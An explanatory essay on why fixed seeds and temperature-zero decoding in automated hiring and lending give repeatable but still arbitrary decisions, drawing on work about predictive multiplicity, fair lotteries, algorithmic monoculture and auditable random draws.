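# Deterministic but arbitrary decisions: why fixed random seeds and zero-temperature decoding do not make automated hiring and lending fair

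## What a fixed seed and temperature zero do to a decision

Many employers and lenders use software to score applicants. A hiring system may read a résumé and return a number, a rank or a word such as "advance" or "reject", and a credit model estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Many of these systems involve chance, either when developers build the model or when it produces an answer, so the same file can get different results on different days. Developers usually try to remove this variation by fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's generator of random-looking numbers, so that it produces the same sequence every time. With a language model, they may also set the temperature to zero. This parameter controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word.

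A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. A decision is arbitrary, in the sense experimenters use, if it depends on something irrelevant to the person's case, such as a seed or the order in which the model received two résumés. (The word also has moral senses, which philosophers have tried to distinguish.) A decision can be both. For example, a lender's system could refuse the same borrower every time because of a seed that a developer chose for no particular reason.

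### From the data to the decision

Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan. The lender's developers have already trained a model on the records of past borrowers, which include income, debts, years at the same address, and whether each person repaid. To train it, they started with a set of numerical weights and adjusted them, over many passes through the data, until the model's predictions fit what happened. The model turns the woman's file into a score, such as an estimated 58% chance that she will repay. If the lender's threshold is 60%, it refuses her.

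Most of the chance in this process comes before she applies. Developers usually split their records at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the rest. If the model is a neural network, its weights start at random values. The training program shuffles the records before each pass and may also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A seed fixes all of these, so another run with the same seed, data, software and hardware should produce the same weights. The seed doesn't affect which people happened to borrow from this lender in earlier years, and so whose records the developers have. It also selects only one of many possible outcomes for each random step. A different seed would have given a different model, perhaps just as accurate overall, that put the woman at 62%. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models with nearly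 equal accuracy give the same person different predictions.

The seed is one of many choices developers make when they build a model. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) sort these choices, from filtering the data to selecting the final model, by how well developers understand their effects. Developers make an intentional choice when they know what it will do, such as picking a simpler model because it is easier to interpret. A conventional choice follows habit or convenience, such as using a popular type of model without checking that it suits the task. An arbitrary choice has no predictable relationship to the finished model, and developers see its effect only after training. The random seed is the standard example. Ganesh and colleagues add that most real choices are a mixture. The loan threshold could be one, since the lender may have calculated 60% from the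 cost of a default and the profit on a good loan, or may have picked it because it is a round number.

A model of this kind needs no randomness after training. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that dropout is normally off when a model is in use, and that scoring is then a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. The lender's system is therefore deterministic when it makes a decision, even if no one sets a seed. The training seed still affects those decisions because it helped determine the weights.

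### Temperature and the near-tie

Language models bring in chance at a later point. Such a model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), developers typically apply temperature when the model is in use, not during training. Lowering it therefore does not change the weights or the logits.

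Suppose that an employer gives a language model a résumé and a job description and asks for one word. Only two tokens have any real chance: "reject", with a logit of 2.04, and "advance", with a logit of 2.00. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.69 and 7.39, so the chance of rejection is 7.69 / 15.08, or 51%. Only the gap between the logits matters, and dividing by the temperature stretches it. At T = 0.1 the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.4, and the chance of rejection rises to 60%. At T = 0.01 the gap is 4 and the chance is 98%. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a special instruction to pick the most probable token every time. This is greedy decoding, and under it the chance of rejection is 100%. (If two tokens tie exactly, Hydari and Iqbal note, the program typically takes whichever has the lower number in the vocabulary.)

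The résumé, the weights and the logits are the same in all four cases. A near-tie has become a certain refusal without any new information about the applicant. Greedy decoding also hides how close the tie was from anyone who sees only the output. Hydari and Iqbal work through an example in which a customer-support system chooses among four actions with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the leading action has a 64% chance and the next has 20%. Greedy decoding picks the leading action every time, just as it picks "reject" every time for the applicant at 51%.

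A sensible argument for still taking the likelier answer is that it is right more often. Suppose the probabilities are well calibrated, so that 90% of applicants with a 90% chance of rejection really are unsuitable. Greedy decoding gets 90% of these cases right. Sampling gets only 82% right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because it advances about 10% of these applicants at random, and most of them are unsuitable. For applicants with a 51% chance of rejection, the advantage shrinks to about one percentage point. Calibration is also a strong assumption, because the probability that a model's next word is "reject" need not be the probability that the applicant would do the job badly.

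Unlike the model in this one-token example, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers cannot switch this off in that model. The logits for the final word then depend on everything the model has already written, so one different token early on can change the result. Temperature zero is also not always available. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a customer sets the temperature to anything but its default, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set it at all. Google documents both a temperature and a seed setting, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the seed as a "best effort" because outputs may still differ when the settings are fixed.

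### A seed as a hidden threshold

An employer that leaves the temperature at 1 can still try to make the system repeatable by fixing the seed. As Hydari and Iqbal describe the sampling, the program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number u between 0 and 1, and outputs the token whose stretch of the line contains u. For the applicant above, "reject" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.51 and "advance" covers the rest. The number u comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its seed.

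Now suppose that the employer's software sends each application as a separate request for one token, and that the generator restarts with the same seed every time. Every applicant then meets the same u. If the seed happens to give u = 0.37, the system rejects everyone whose probability of rejection exceeds 37%. If another seed gives u = 0.80, the system rejects only the people above 80%. Here is the result for five applicants, with greedy decoding for comparison:

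| Chance of rejection at T = 1 | Seed that gives u = 0.37 | Seed that gives u = 0.80 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | advance | advance | advance |
| 45% | reject | advance | advance |
| 51% | reject | advance | reject |
| 75% | reject | advance | reject |
| 90% | reject | reject | reject |

Three of the five applicants get a different answer when the seed changes. The seed has acted as a hidden threshold, since it appears in no hiring policy and nobody has weighed it against the needs of the job. Its value is arbitrary. The sample code on Microsoft's *reproducible output* page uses 42, and Google Cloud uses 5. The order of the vocabulary also affects the decision. If "advance" came first on the line, u = 0.37 would advance everyone with more than a 37% chance of advancing. The bar for rejection would move to 63%, so the applicant at 51% would get through.

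With two options, greedy decoding also amounts to a known threshold of 50%. But an employer who weighed missing a good candidate against interviewing a weak one would have no particular reason to choose 50%.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, formally study how best to turn a stochastic classifier into a deterministic one. The stochastic classifier is a function f that gives each person x a probability f(x) of a positive decision. A simple method is to draw one threshold r at random between 0 and 1, use it for everyone, and give a positive decision to each person for whom f(x) ≥ r. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) treats an ordinary fixed threshold as a special case of a random threshold, one whose distribution puts all its weight on a single value.

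A shared draw is appealing because it tends to treat similar people alike. If two nearly identical applicants have rejection chances of 49% and 51%, they get different answers only when u falls between 0.49 and 0.51, which happens 2% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if f satisfies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α · d(x, x′) + β, then the random threshold satisfies the same inequality on average over r. Here d measures how different two people are, and α and β are constants.

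A system could instead give each applicant a separate draw, for instance by deriving the seed from the application number. Repeat runs would still give the same results, but the two similar applicants would now get different answers about half the time. An earlier method by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan works similarly, assigning a pseudo-random threshold to each small group of inputs. Wu and colleagues show that this method can be almost as unfair to similar people as tossing a coin for each of them.

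Separate draws keep the totals steady. If 1,000 applicants each have a 51% chance of rejection, separate draws would reject about 510 of them, while a shared draw would reject all or none. The fairness guarantee for the shared draw also holds only on average over the possible thresholds, and each applicant faces only one. Once r is drawn, the person just below it and the person just above it get opposite answers every time. Wu and colleagues prove that no finite set of deterministic rules can avoid this completely. Any yes-or-no rule that doesn't give everyone the same answer has a boundary somewhere, with very similar people on either side.

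### What repeatability leaves open

Besides repeatability, an applicant can want accuracy, relevant reasons that justify the decision, and a way to challenge it. A deterministic system may provide none of these three.

A deterministic system can still be inaccurate. A credit program that treats monthly income as annual income will repeat the error on every run. Hydari and Iqbal write that determinism "is not the same thing as quality" and point out that greedy decoding can make a model's text repetitive. A system can also be accurate without producing the same output each time. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96%, although the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

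An employer who can interview only half of a large pool of equally qualified applicants might reject everyone with an odd application number. This rule gives the same result every time, and because the applicants are equally qualified, it makes no more mistakes than any other rule would. But it rejects people for a reason that has nothing to do with them.

Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn the basis of a decision, dispute it and get it corrected. Suppose a lender refuses a borrower because her credit file still shows a debt she has paid off, but tells her only that she did not meet its criteria. She can reapply and get the same refusal every time without learning which entry to correct. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper on high-stakes uses of AI, argues that an answer should be correct, that it should be the same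 tomorrow, and that an independent party should be able to break it down and reconstruct it from the same inputs. A fixed seed helps keep the answer the same, but it helps with reconstruction only if the lender records the seed and hands it over.

### The case for determinism

There are still some strong reasons to want a deterministic system in hiring and lending, and the most important is probably auditing. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compares five systems that recommend actions for students, submitting each case ten times to each system and counting how often the recommendation differs from the first one. The two deterministic systems never differ, which the paper treats as guaranteed by their construction. If the three systems that use language models vary, a student who asks twice can get different advice, nobody can validate the logs afterwards, and staff cannot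 tell which recommendation was correct. Similarly, if a lender's auditor reruns a refused application and gets an approval, the log may be false, or the model may have sampled a different token. Even *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference in language models, grants that determinism ideally improves trust, debugging and auditing.

A fixed seed makes debugging easier because it rules out random sampling as the cause of a changed result. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for testing a system before release and for replaying an incident afterwards. If an applicant's result changes after an update while the seed and temperature stay the same, developers can look for the cause in the prompt, the surrounding software or a new version of the model. Replay works only if the operator has logged the full input and the settings. Hydari and Iqbal do not conclude that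 systems in live use should always be deterministic.

Another argument for determinism is equal treatment. If two people submit identical files, a system that samples may advance one and reject the other. Wu and colleagues give a similar reason to avoid stochastic classifiers, which is that treating the same individual differently on different occasions offends intuitive notions of fairness. In *What is a deterministic model in hiring and why does it matter?*, written for Hubert, a company that sells deterministic scoring to recruiters, Östgren (2026) claims that inconsistent scoring is "unfair by definition" and that nobody can audit such a process for bias. But an auditor can run a random system many times and compare the average results for different groups, though this takes more work. Östgren also says that recruiters can see the exact logic behind a deterministic model's score, because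 the model applies criteria and weights that people set in advance. That benefit comes from the explicit criteria, which a large neural network under greedy decoding can lack while being just as deterministic.

Determinism can also stop a manager from rerunning the system until a favoured candidate advances. The applicant in the near-tie has a 49% chance of advancing on each independent run, so five runs give her a 97% chance of advancing at least once. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who keeps querying a stochastic classifier that is right 99% of the time on each input will probably get a mistake within a few hundred attempts. A fixed seed prevents this kind of rerunning only if the manager cannot choose the seed. Otherwise the manager can try different seeds until the favoured candidate advances and keep the one that worked, and the result will still be reproducible.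 The employer therefore has to commit to the seed before the applications arrive.

Organ allocation shows how much auditing can matter. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, describes a 2012 scandal in Germany in which transplant centres came under criminal investigation because doctors had falsified the severity of their patients' illnesses. Dozens of patients had received organs ahead of others, and donations fell by around 30% in the next year. When Walsh later helped to update a multinational system for matching organs to patients, the new rule was explicitly required to be deterministic so that auditors could check it. A deterministic rule would not have stopped those doctors, because it produces the same wrong ranking from the falsified data on every run. But an auditor can recompute the ranking from the recorded data and, if it matches the original, knows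 to look for fraud in the data.

Walsh's complaints about random rules carry over to hiring. After a one-off draw, the organiser cannot easily show that it was fair, and the loser has little option but to trust whoever ran it. Even with repeated draws, an auditor may need to see a great many before reaching a confident conclusion. But Walsh also stresses the weaknesses of deterministic rules. When two candidates are essentially equivalent, a deterministic rule has to separate them by something, perhaps a surname or a file number, which may unfairly favour one of them. When allocating houses among people, a random rule can be efficient, treat everyone anonymously and give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but provably no deterministic rule can do all three.

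Walsh's solution is to have the participants supply the randomness. To choose among n alternatives, each participant submits a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The rule divides the sum of these numbers by n and uses the remainder to pick the winner, a calculation anyone can check afterwards. If nobody sees the other numbers before choosing, and at least one participant picks at random with every number equally likely, the remainder is random too.

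## Philosophical arguments: arbitrary decisions and fair lotteries

Rejecting everyone with an odd application number looks unfair, and so does a loan refusal that depends on a training seed. Yet people often call a lottery fair, although its result has nothing to do with the applicants either. Philosophers who write about automated hiring and lending have tried to explain the difference, and they disagree about whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone.

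### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Creel and Hellman (2022) begin *The Algorithmic Leviathan* by asking what an applicant means when she complains that a decision was arbitrary. She might mean that she could not have predicted it, that no rule constrained it, or that it was unreasonable.

Determinism makes decisions only partly predictable for applicants. A borrower who reapplies with the same file can predict the second answer from the first, but she could not predict the first, because she knew neither the model's weights nor the seed. Creel and Hellman accept that people need some predictability to plan their lives, but they doubt that applicants have a general right to it. An employer who advertises certain qualifications may be an exception, since people spend time applying because of the advertisement. Even then, they think that if the employer interviews three candidates with those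 qualifications and realises that the job needs something else, she can hire a fourth person without wronging the three. When an employer does wrong applicants by departing from the advertised criteria, she does so by breaking a promise.

A deterministic algorithm is clearly not arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained by rules, because it is itself a rule and its operator can reproduce the results. The same is mostly true of a randomised algorithm, since the same procedure governs every draw. To the objection that a rule nobody can understand is no real constraint, Creel and Hellman respond with the example of an employer who announces that he will hire whomever he wants. He may follow a consistent pattern that neither he nor the applicants can put into words, and it isn't clear that this wrongs anyone. They see good reasons to make lenders explain refusals, since an explanation can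 expose the use of race or sex, show a borrower what to change, or reveal that her file wrongly records a bankruptcy. But these reasons would apply to any lending rule, arbitrary or not.

The remaining meaning of "arbitrary" is unreasonableness, which Creel and Hellman consider the most plausible and which determinism does not remove. If a lender had a duty to act for the public's or the borrower's benefit, an unreasonable refusal would be wrong because it breached that duty. So they define the complaint by the lender's own aims. A selection method is arbitrary if the evidence suggests that it serves those aims badly over the whole run of cases. One mistaken refusal does not show this, because every method makes mistakes. Their example is a model trained on data in which the few graduates of Williams College all happened to default. The model would then reject every later Williams graduate,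 which would cost the lender money.

This definition is narrower than the one experimenters use. When two seeds produce equally accurate models that disagree about a borrower, both models serve the lender's aims equally well. Using the one that refuses her is therefore not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, even though the refusal depends on the seed. They acknowledge that a lender who picks a best-performing model acts rationally but has no self-interested reason to prefer it to others that perform equally well.

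### Why a single refusal may wrong nobody

This complaint seems odd because it implies that the lender owes the borrower a duty to pursue its own profit efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no such duty. The lender should consider how its choices affect her, but it does not owe her competence at making money. Similarly, a hiring manager who interviews only people in purple shoelaces will probably hire worse staff, and on this view that is the manager's loss.

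Refusing someone a job because of her race or sex is wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness. These traits sometimes correlate with things an employer cares about, so the refusal can serve the employer's aims and still wrong her. A ban on irrational criteria might still help to catch hidden discrimination, because an irrational criterion can be a sign of it. US courts use "rationality review" of government action partly for this purpose.

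The most intuitive reply is that employers should treat like cases alike. If this means applying the rule consistently, a deterministic system does so perfectly. If the complaint is about the content of the rule, whether two people are alike depends on what they are being selected for. A tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike for a widget factory, but not for a men's basketball team. If the factory's algorithm selects her and rejects him, the factory misses out on a good worker. Creel and Hellman conclude that the complaint is again that the company serves its own ends badly.

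This is convincing when the factory could have hired both, and weaker when there are too few jobs. Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants of whom ten are qualified. One model finds nine of the ten and misses Juan, while an equally accurate model finds Juan and misses Alice. If the company has ten jobs, a better model would find all ten, and treating like cases alike would also benefit the company. If it has nine jobs, one qualified applicant must lose however good the model is, and the company does equally well whoever it is. If Juan loses, he cannot complain that the company acted against its own interests. He can only ask why he should be the one to lose, and efficiency gives no reason to reject him rather than another qualified applicant.

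The argument also applies less widely when the state makes the decision. Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate, and US public agencies have further duties. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) bases a standard called procedural regularity on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which courts have long read as requiring rules that apply generally and do not target individuals. Under this standard, an agency must apply the same rule to everyone, fix that rule before it knows whom it will judge, be able to reproduce each decision, and keep any random input beyond the control of interested parties. A state lending programme with a fixed seed could easily be consistent and reproducible, but it would still fail the standard if the official who chose the seed was related to an applicant. Kroll and colleagues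 add that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. For example, a rule that rejected every odd-numbered application could satisfy the standard.

### The same refusal ten times

Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many employers or lenders rely on the same model. Suppose a borderline applicant has an even chance at each of ten firms. If the firms decide independently, the probability that all ten reject her is (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000. If they all use one deterministic model, the probability is one in two, and the choice of model determines the result before she applies. She gets five acceptances on average in both cases, but with the shared model she gets either ten or none.

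Partial sharing falls in between. If five of the firms share a model and the other five decide independently, the chance of ten refusals is one in 64. If two vendors serve five firms each, it is one in four.

Determinism contributes to this effect because it makes each employer's decisions consistent and also makes employers that use the same model agree with one another. In the earlier example, a language model gives a résumé a 51% chance of "reject". If ten employers use that model at temperature 1 and each samples independently, all ten reject the applicant about once in 840 times. Under greedy decoding, all ten reject her every time.

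This kind of sharing seems common among large employers. Creel and Hellman reported that over a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same screening vendor, HireVue, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) later put the figure above 60%. A vendor can tailor its models to each client, but the tailored models may still give correlated results. Models from rival vendors can also give similar results if they are trained on the same data. Creel and Hellman point to ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs. Models trained on it learned to rely on background textures, and so mistook a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. Creel and Hellman expect shared data to have the same effect in hiring and lending, where good data is expensive and the law restricts what firms can use. Field studies have since examined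 how often employers turn away the same people.

Someone whom most employers or lenders refuse loses far more than someone refused by only one. Creel and Hellman list several moral theories that would object to this exclusion, for instance because it limits her freedom or stops her from developing her abilities, but they leave the full argument to other work. They claim that a harm this large needs a justification. Lenders have at least a weak justification if the model serves their aims, though it may not be enough, and they have none if the model is arbitrary.

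Their preferred remedy therefore targets the repetition. Breaking up dominant vendors would help, but not if the remaining ones all train on the same data. So they adopt a proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues to keep a set of models that perform about equally well and pick one at random for each decision. Juan and Alice would then each get through at some firms, and anyone who got through would have been recommended by a good model.

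### Claims and chances

This remedy adds a random draw to a process that already depends on a seed. It can still be an improvement because an employer can have a reason for holding the draw, even though nobody can give Juan a reason why Alice won it. Creel and Hellman note that believing a lottery to be the fairest method is such a reason, even if the applicant does not share that belief.

In 1990, the philosopher John Broome set out an influential account of why lotteries are fair. It rests on the idea of a claim, which Jain and colleagues explain as something a person is owed for reasons of fairness, because of need, desert or merit. Suppose two patients have waited equally long for one kidney and are alike in every other relevant way. Their claims are equal, and the doctors cannot divide the kidney. If the doctors simply give it to one patient, they override the other's equal claim. If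 they toss a coin, the loser has at least had a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, also argues that lotteries are fair because an equal chance stands in for an equal claim, and adds that they keep out unjust influences. Even so, there was considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove in England began to allocate school places by lottery.

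Broome holds that fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that fairness is perfectly achieved if all candidates get the same quantity of a good, even if they get none. On this view, an employer who cancels a vacancy is perfectly fair to the applicants. Broome thinks other values can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He holds that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that one should save the five anyway because that does much more good.

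Claims are rarely exactly equal. Broome finds it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he proposes a weighted lottery. In *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, Sharadin (2016) describes the proposal as matching each person's relative chance of winning to the relative strength of her claim.

This applies to hiring only if applicants have claims on a private employer. Jain and colleagues say that nobody has a claim to work at a company with no vacancies, but that an opening creates claims based on merit. Someone who thinks employers owe applicants only honesty and freedom from discrimination would deny that an opening creates such claims, and for them the case for randomness has to rest on the harm of repeated exclusion.

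### Weighted lotteries

Jain and colleagues turn Broome's idea into a procedure. Each person i has a claim c_i between 0 and 1, and there are k places for n people. The lottery fills one place at a time, and in round t it picks person i with probability

w_{i,t} = c_i / C_t

where C_t is the sum of the claims of everyone not yet picked. If three candidates have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances of getting the first place are 45%, 30% and 25%. If the strongest candidate wins it, the other two have chances of about 55% and 45% for the second. Under this rule a stronger claim always brings a better chance, and any claim above zero brings some chance. Simply taking the k strongest claims gives no chance to anyone below the cut, and treats the person just below it no better than the person at the bottom.

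To measure repeated refusals, they use the systemic exclusion rate (SER):

SER = E_i [ Π_{j=1}^{m} 1(o_i^(j) = 0) ]

Here o_i^(j) is the outcome that decision-maker j gives person i, with 0 for a refusal. The term 1(...) equals 1 if that decision-maker refuses the person and 0 otherwise, so the product over all m decision-makers equals 1 only for someone whom all of them refuse. Averaging over people gives the share with no acceptances. For a pool of only borderline applicants like the one above, the expected rate is about 0.1% if ten firms decide independently and 50% if they all share one model.

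Jain and colleagues simulated five distributions of claims, including a bell curve and one with many weak claims. Each decision-maker saw a slightly noisy version of the claims. In every distribution, the weighted lottery substantially reduced the exclusion rate compared with taking the top k. It also reduced expected utility (measured as the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices), more so when places were scarcer.

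A partial lottery sacrifices less expected utility. An employer with 100 applicants and 20 interviews would invite the top ten outright, then hold a weighted lottery for the other ten interviews among the applicants ranked 11 to 30. When claims were normally distributed and there were places for a quarter of the people, a partial lottery lowered expected utility by 2% and cut the exclusion rate by over 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

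They also used Swiss data from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people who had not received support such as job-search help or training. Three types of model predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year. Offering help to the quarter with the highest predicted risk would have picked the right people 63.3% of the time on average, and a partial lottery lowered this by 0.8%. In another version, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave a place to anyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. They filled the remaining places by lottery, weighting each person by the number of models that ranked them in the top quarter. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the success rate fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%, although the lottery filled about a third of the places.

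These figures are probably the best answer to the objection that lotteries sacrifice accuracy. Jain and colleagues also argue that some of the apparent loss isn't real, because a strict ranking implies more certainty than the data supports. But even the best Swiss models were wrong about more than a third of the people they selected, and a lender whose model was much better at separating good borrowers from bad ones would probably lose more accuracy by randomising.

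A weighted lottery can also deny a good to someone with an overwhelming claim. In a case that Jain and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Brad Hooker, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 99% chance of surviving with it while the other has a 1% chance. The lottery gives the kidney to the second patient once in 100 times, which seems very unfair to the first. The problem gets much worse when many people have weak claims. An excellent candidate with a claim of 0.9, competing against 100 people with claims of 0.05, would get the job only 15% of the time. A partial lottery avoids most such results by keeping clear cases out of the draw, but someone still has to decide which cases are clear, and anyone just below the lottery's lower limit has no chance.

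The strength of a claim is also hard to measure, and some philosophers reject Broome's theory for that reason. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of scoring people has the same difficulty. They seem right, but any bias in the scores then carries over to the weights in a lottery.

### The defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (April 2026) reply in detail to the whole argument from exclusion. They compare monoculture, in which all firms use one algorithm, with polyculture, in which firms use different ones. Their main point is that a person can take only one job. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate on a shared list, the second firm has to move down the list, so someone rejected by the first may still be hired by the second. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job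 under either system.

They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible rankings, and a given candidate is left jobless in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the candidate is left jobless in 12 of them. Her risk is one in three either way.

In the ten-firm example, if 1,000 borderline applicants each apply to ten independent firms, about 999 get at least one acceptance, compared with about 500 on average under a shared model. If every acceptance led to a job, the independent firms would have created almost twice as many jobs, so the example assumes that the firms are screening applicants and that one person can receive ten interview invitations. The same is true of the simulations by Jain and colleagues, in which several decision-makers can select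 the same person. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job, beyond some practice and confidence. But an interview lets a recruiter notice a good candidate whom the model underrates, which can change who gets the job even if it cannot change the number of people hired.

Hedden and Raghavan extend their point to lending, because creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This extension seems less secure than the argument about hiring, because a lender that refuses everyone below a 60% chance of repayment does not move down its list when a better-rated borrower takes a mortgage elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture excludes more people if the threshold stays fixed under both systems. They object only that, in hiring, a fixed threshold would assume extra jobs.

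A critic could accept the numbers but object to the chances candidates get. When firms share a model, each candidate's chance of a job seems to be 0 or 1, while different models seem to give most people something in between. Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture, where firms share an algorithm, need not be deterministic, since firms experiment with their algorithms and a shared algorithm can itself behave randomly. Polyculture, where each firm has its own algorithm, can be deterministic too, if every algorithm is deterministic and the firms hire in a fixed order. In practice the order varies, and under polyculture it can change who gets hired. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and the first ranks three candidates A, B, C while the second ranks them A, C, B. Candidate B misses out if the first firm hires first, and C misses out if the second does.

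They also deny that intermediate chances are necessarily fairer. Job candidates differ in merit, and perhaps fairness requires giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Broome disagrees, but they point out that he offers no real argument beyond finding his view plausible. Even if he is right, and two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, a deterministic model that gives them 100% and 0% comes closer to this than a coin toss does. That is a good reason not to randomise carelessly, but near a tie the same comparison supports a lottery, because 50% and 50% is much closer to 51% and 49% than 100% and 0% is.

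Monoculture might still leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so the people at the bottom will change. Polyculture can also leave the same person out repeatedly. If one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, then A and C get the jobs and B gets nothing. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again. Neither point helps a borrower whose circumstances stay the same and who is just below the line because of a seed, since she stays there for as long as the model is in use.

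Whether a shared algorithm or a mixture is more likely to exclude an entire social group depends on which algorithms are available. If every algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group entirely, while a mixture might not. If none of them does this, a shared algorithm is safer, because a mixture could still exclude everyone in some group by chance. Discrimination may also be easier to detect when all results come from a single ranking.

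Hedden and Raghavan do find that polyculture has an advantage, because the firms have more information between them. They simulated 1,000 candidates of varying quality and gave the firms noisy estimates of each one. Firms with separate estimates hired better candidates overall than firms that shared one estimate of the same reliability. A shared score that averaged all the separate estimates did slightly better still, though they concede that building such a score may be impractical. They also acknowledge that their models leave out much of real hiring, in which people do not apply to every firm and firms do not all advertise at once. They argue strongly about how many people end up without a job, but they do not show that a training seed is a fair way to decide which people those are.

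### A fair draw and a fixed seed

A developer might argue that the seed already provides a lottery, because nobody chose it to favour anyone and another seed would have helped other people. Kroll and colleagues give conditions for a fair draw that can be used to test this argument. The operator must not control the outcome or be able to predict it, and the first result must be binding, so that nobody can rerun the program until a preferred applicant wins.

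| | Fair draw | Seed fixed when the model is trained |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks it? | Several parties, or a public procedure | The developer |
| When? | After applications close | Before anyone applies |
| Can insiders know the result early? | No | Yes, by running the model on a person's file |
| Can they try again? | No | Yes, by retraining with another seed |
| What chance does an applicant have? | A real one until the draw | 0 or 1 by the time she applies |
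| What happens if she reapplies? | A new draw | The same answer |

In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) argues that the organiser of a lottery should be able to tell the loser, truthfully, that she could easily have won. A coin toss meets this standard. He contrasts it with a case based on the lotteries that once allocated places on some Dutch university courses. An official finds two people's lottery numbers 25 years later and uses them to decide who gets some quite different good. The numbers came from a fair draw, but with another number the loser would have studied in another city and become a rather different person, so it is unconvincing to tell her that she could easily have won.

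A model's seed resembles the old lottery number in that the random event happened long before anyone used its result. The seed is better in one respect, because it has usually had no influence on the applicant's life, so the same person could have met a luckier model. The resemblance grows if the model has already been refusing her for years. Spiekermann also describes the disappointment of learning that one's hopes were in vain from the start, which applies to her first application. Broome similarly thinks that a candidate has a complaint if her winning was "never on the cards".

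A fixed seed may still prevent favouritism. Spiekermann explains that a procedure can exclude partial motives even when its outcome is already determined, provided nobody knows the outcome. A developer who set the seed to 42 without testing alternatives has favoured no one, but this is difficult to prove to an applicant who suspects otherwise. Saunders gives a related reason to prefer a deliberately arranged lottery to a "natural" one that people suspect of bias.

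A random draw is also harder to audit, as Walsh complained. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* gives the example of a traveller whom airport officials say they picked at random, as one of an unlucky 5%. She cannot tell whether they singled her out. Kroll writes in a post for the London School of Economics that publishing the software is not enough, because the random numbers may come from the time of day or mouse movements, which no reviewer can recreate.

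Kroll and colleagues propose recording the seed so that an auditor can replay the draw. To stop the operator from choosing a seed that suits it, they use a cryptographic commitment. The operator publishes a short code that fixes a value without revealing it, and later releases a key that lets anyone confirm the value has not changed.

Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) gives an example involving the TSA, the US agency that screens air travellers. Each morning the agency picks a secret number R and commits to it. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number S, and the sum R + S becomes the key for the day. The key and a traveller's name determine whether officers search that person. Travellers can't predict whether they will be searched because they don't know R, and the agency can't choose the key because it committed to R before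 the roll. At the end of the day the agency reveals R, so travellers can check it against the commitment and verify their own results.

An employer would need to change the sequence of steps slightly, committing to the software, the list of applicants, their scores and their order before holding the public draw. If the key existed before applications closed, a manager could work out which entries would win and arrange for a friend to have one of them. Kroll and colleagues also warn that an operator can cheat by changing the order in which the program considers people, so that favoured applicants get favourable random values. The draw could also combine numbers from several parties, as in Walsh's scheme.

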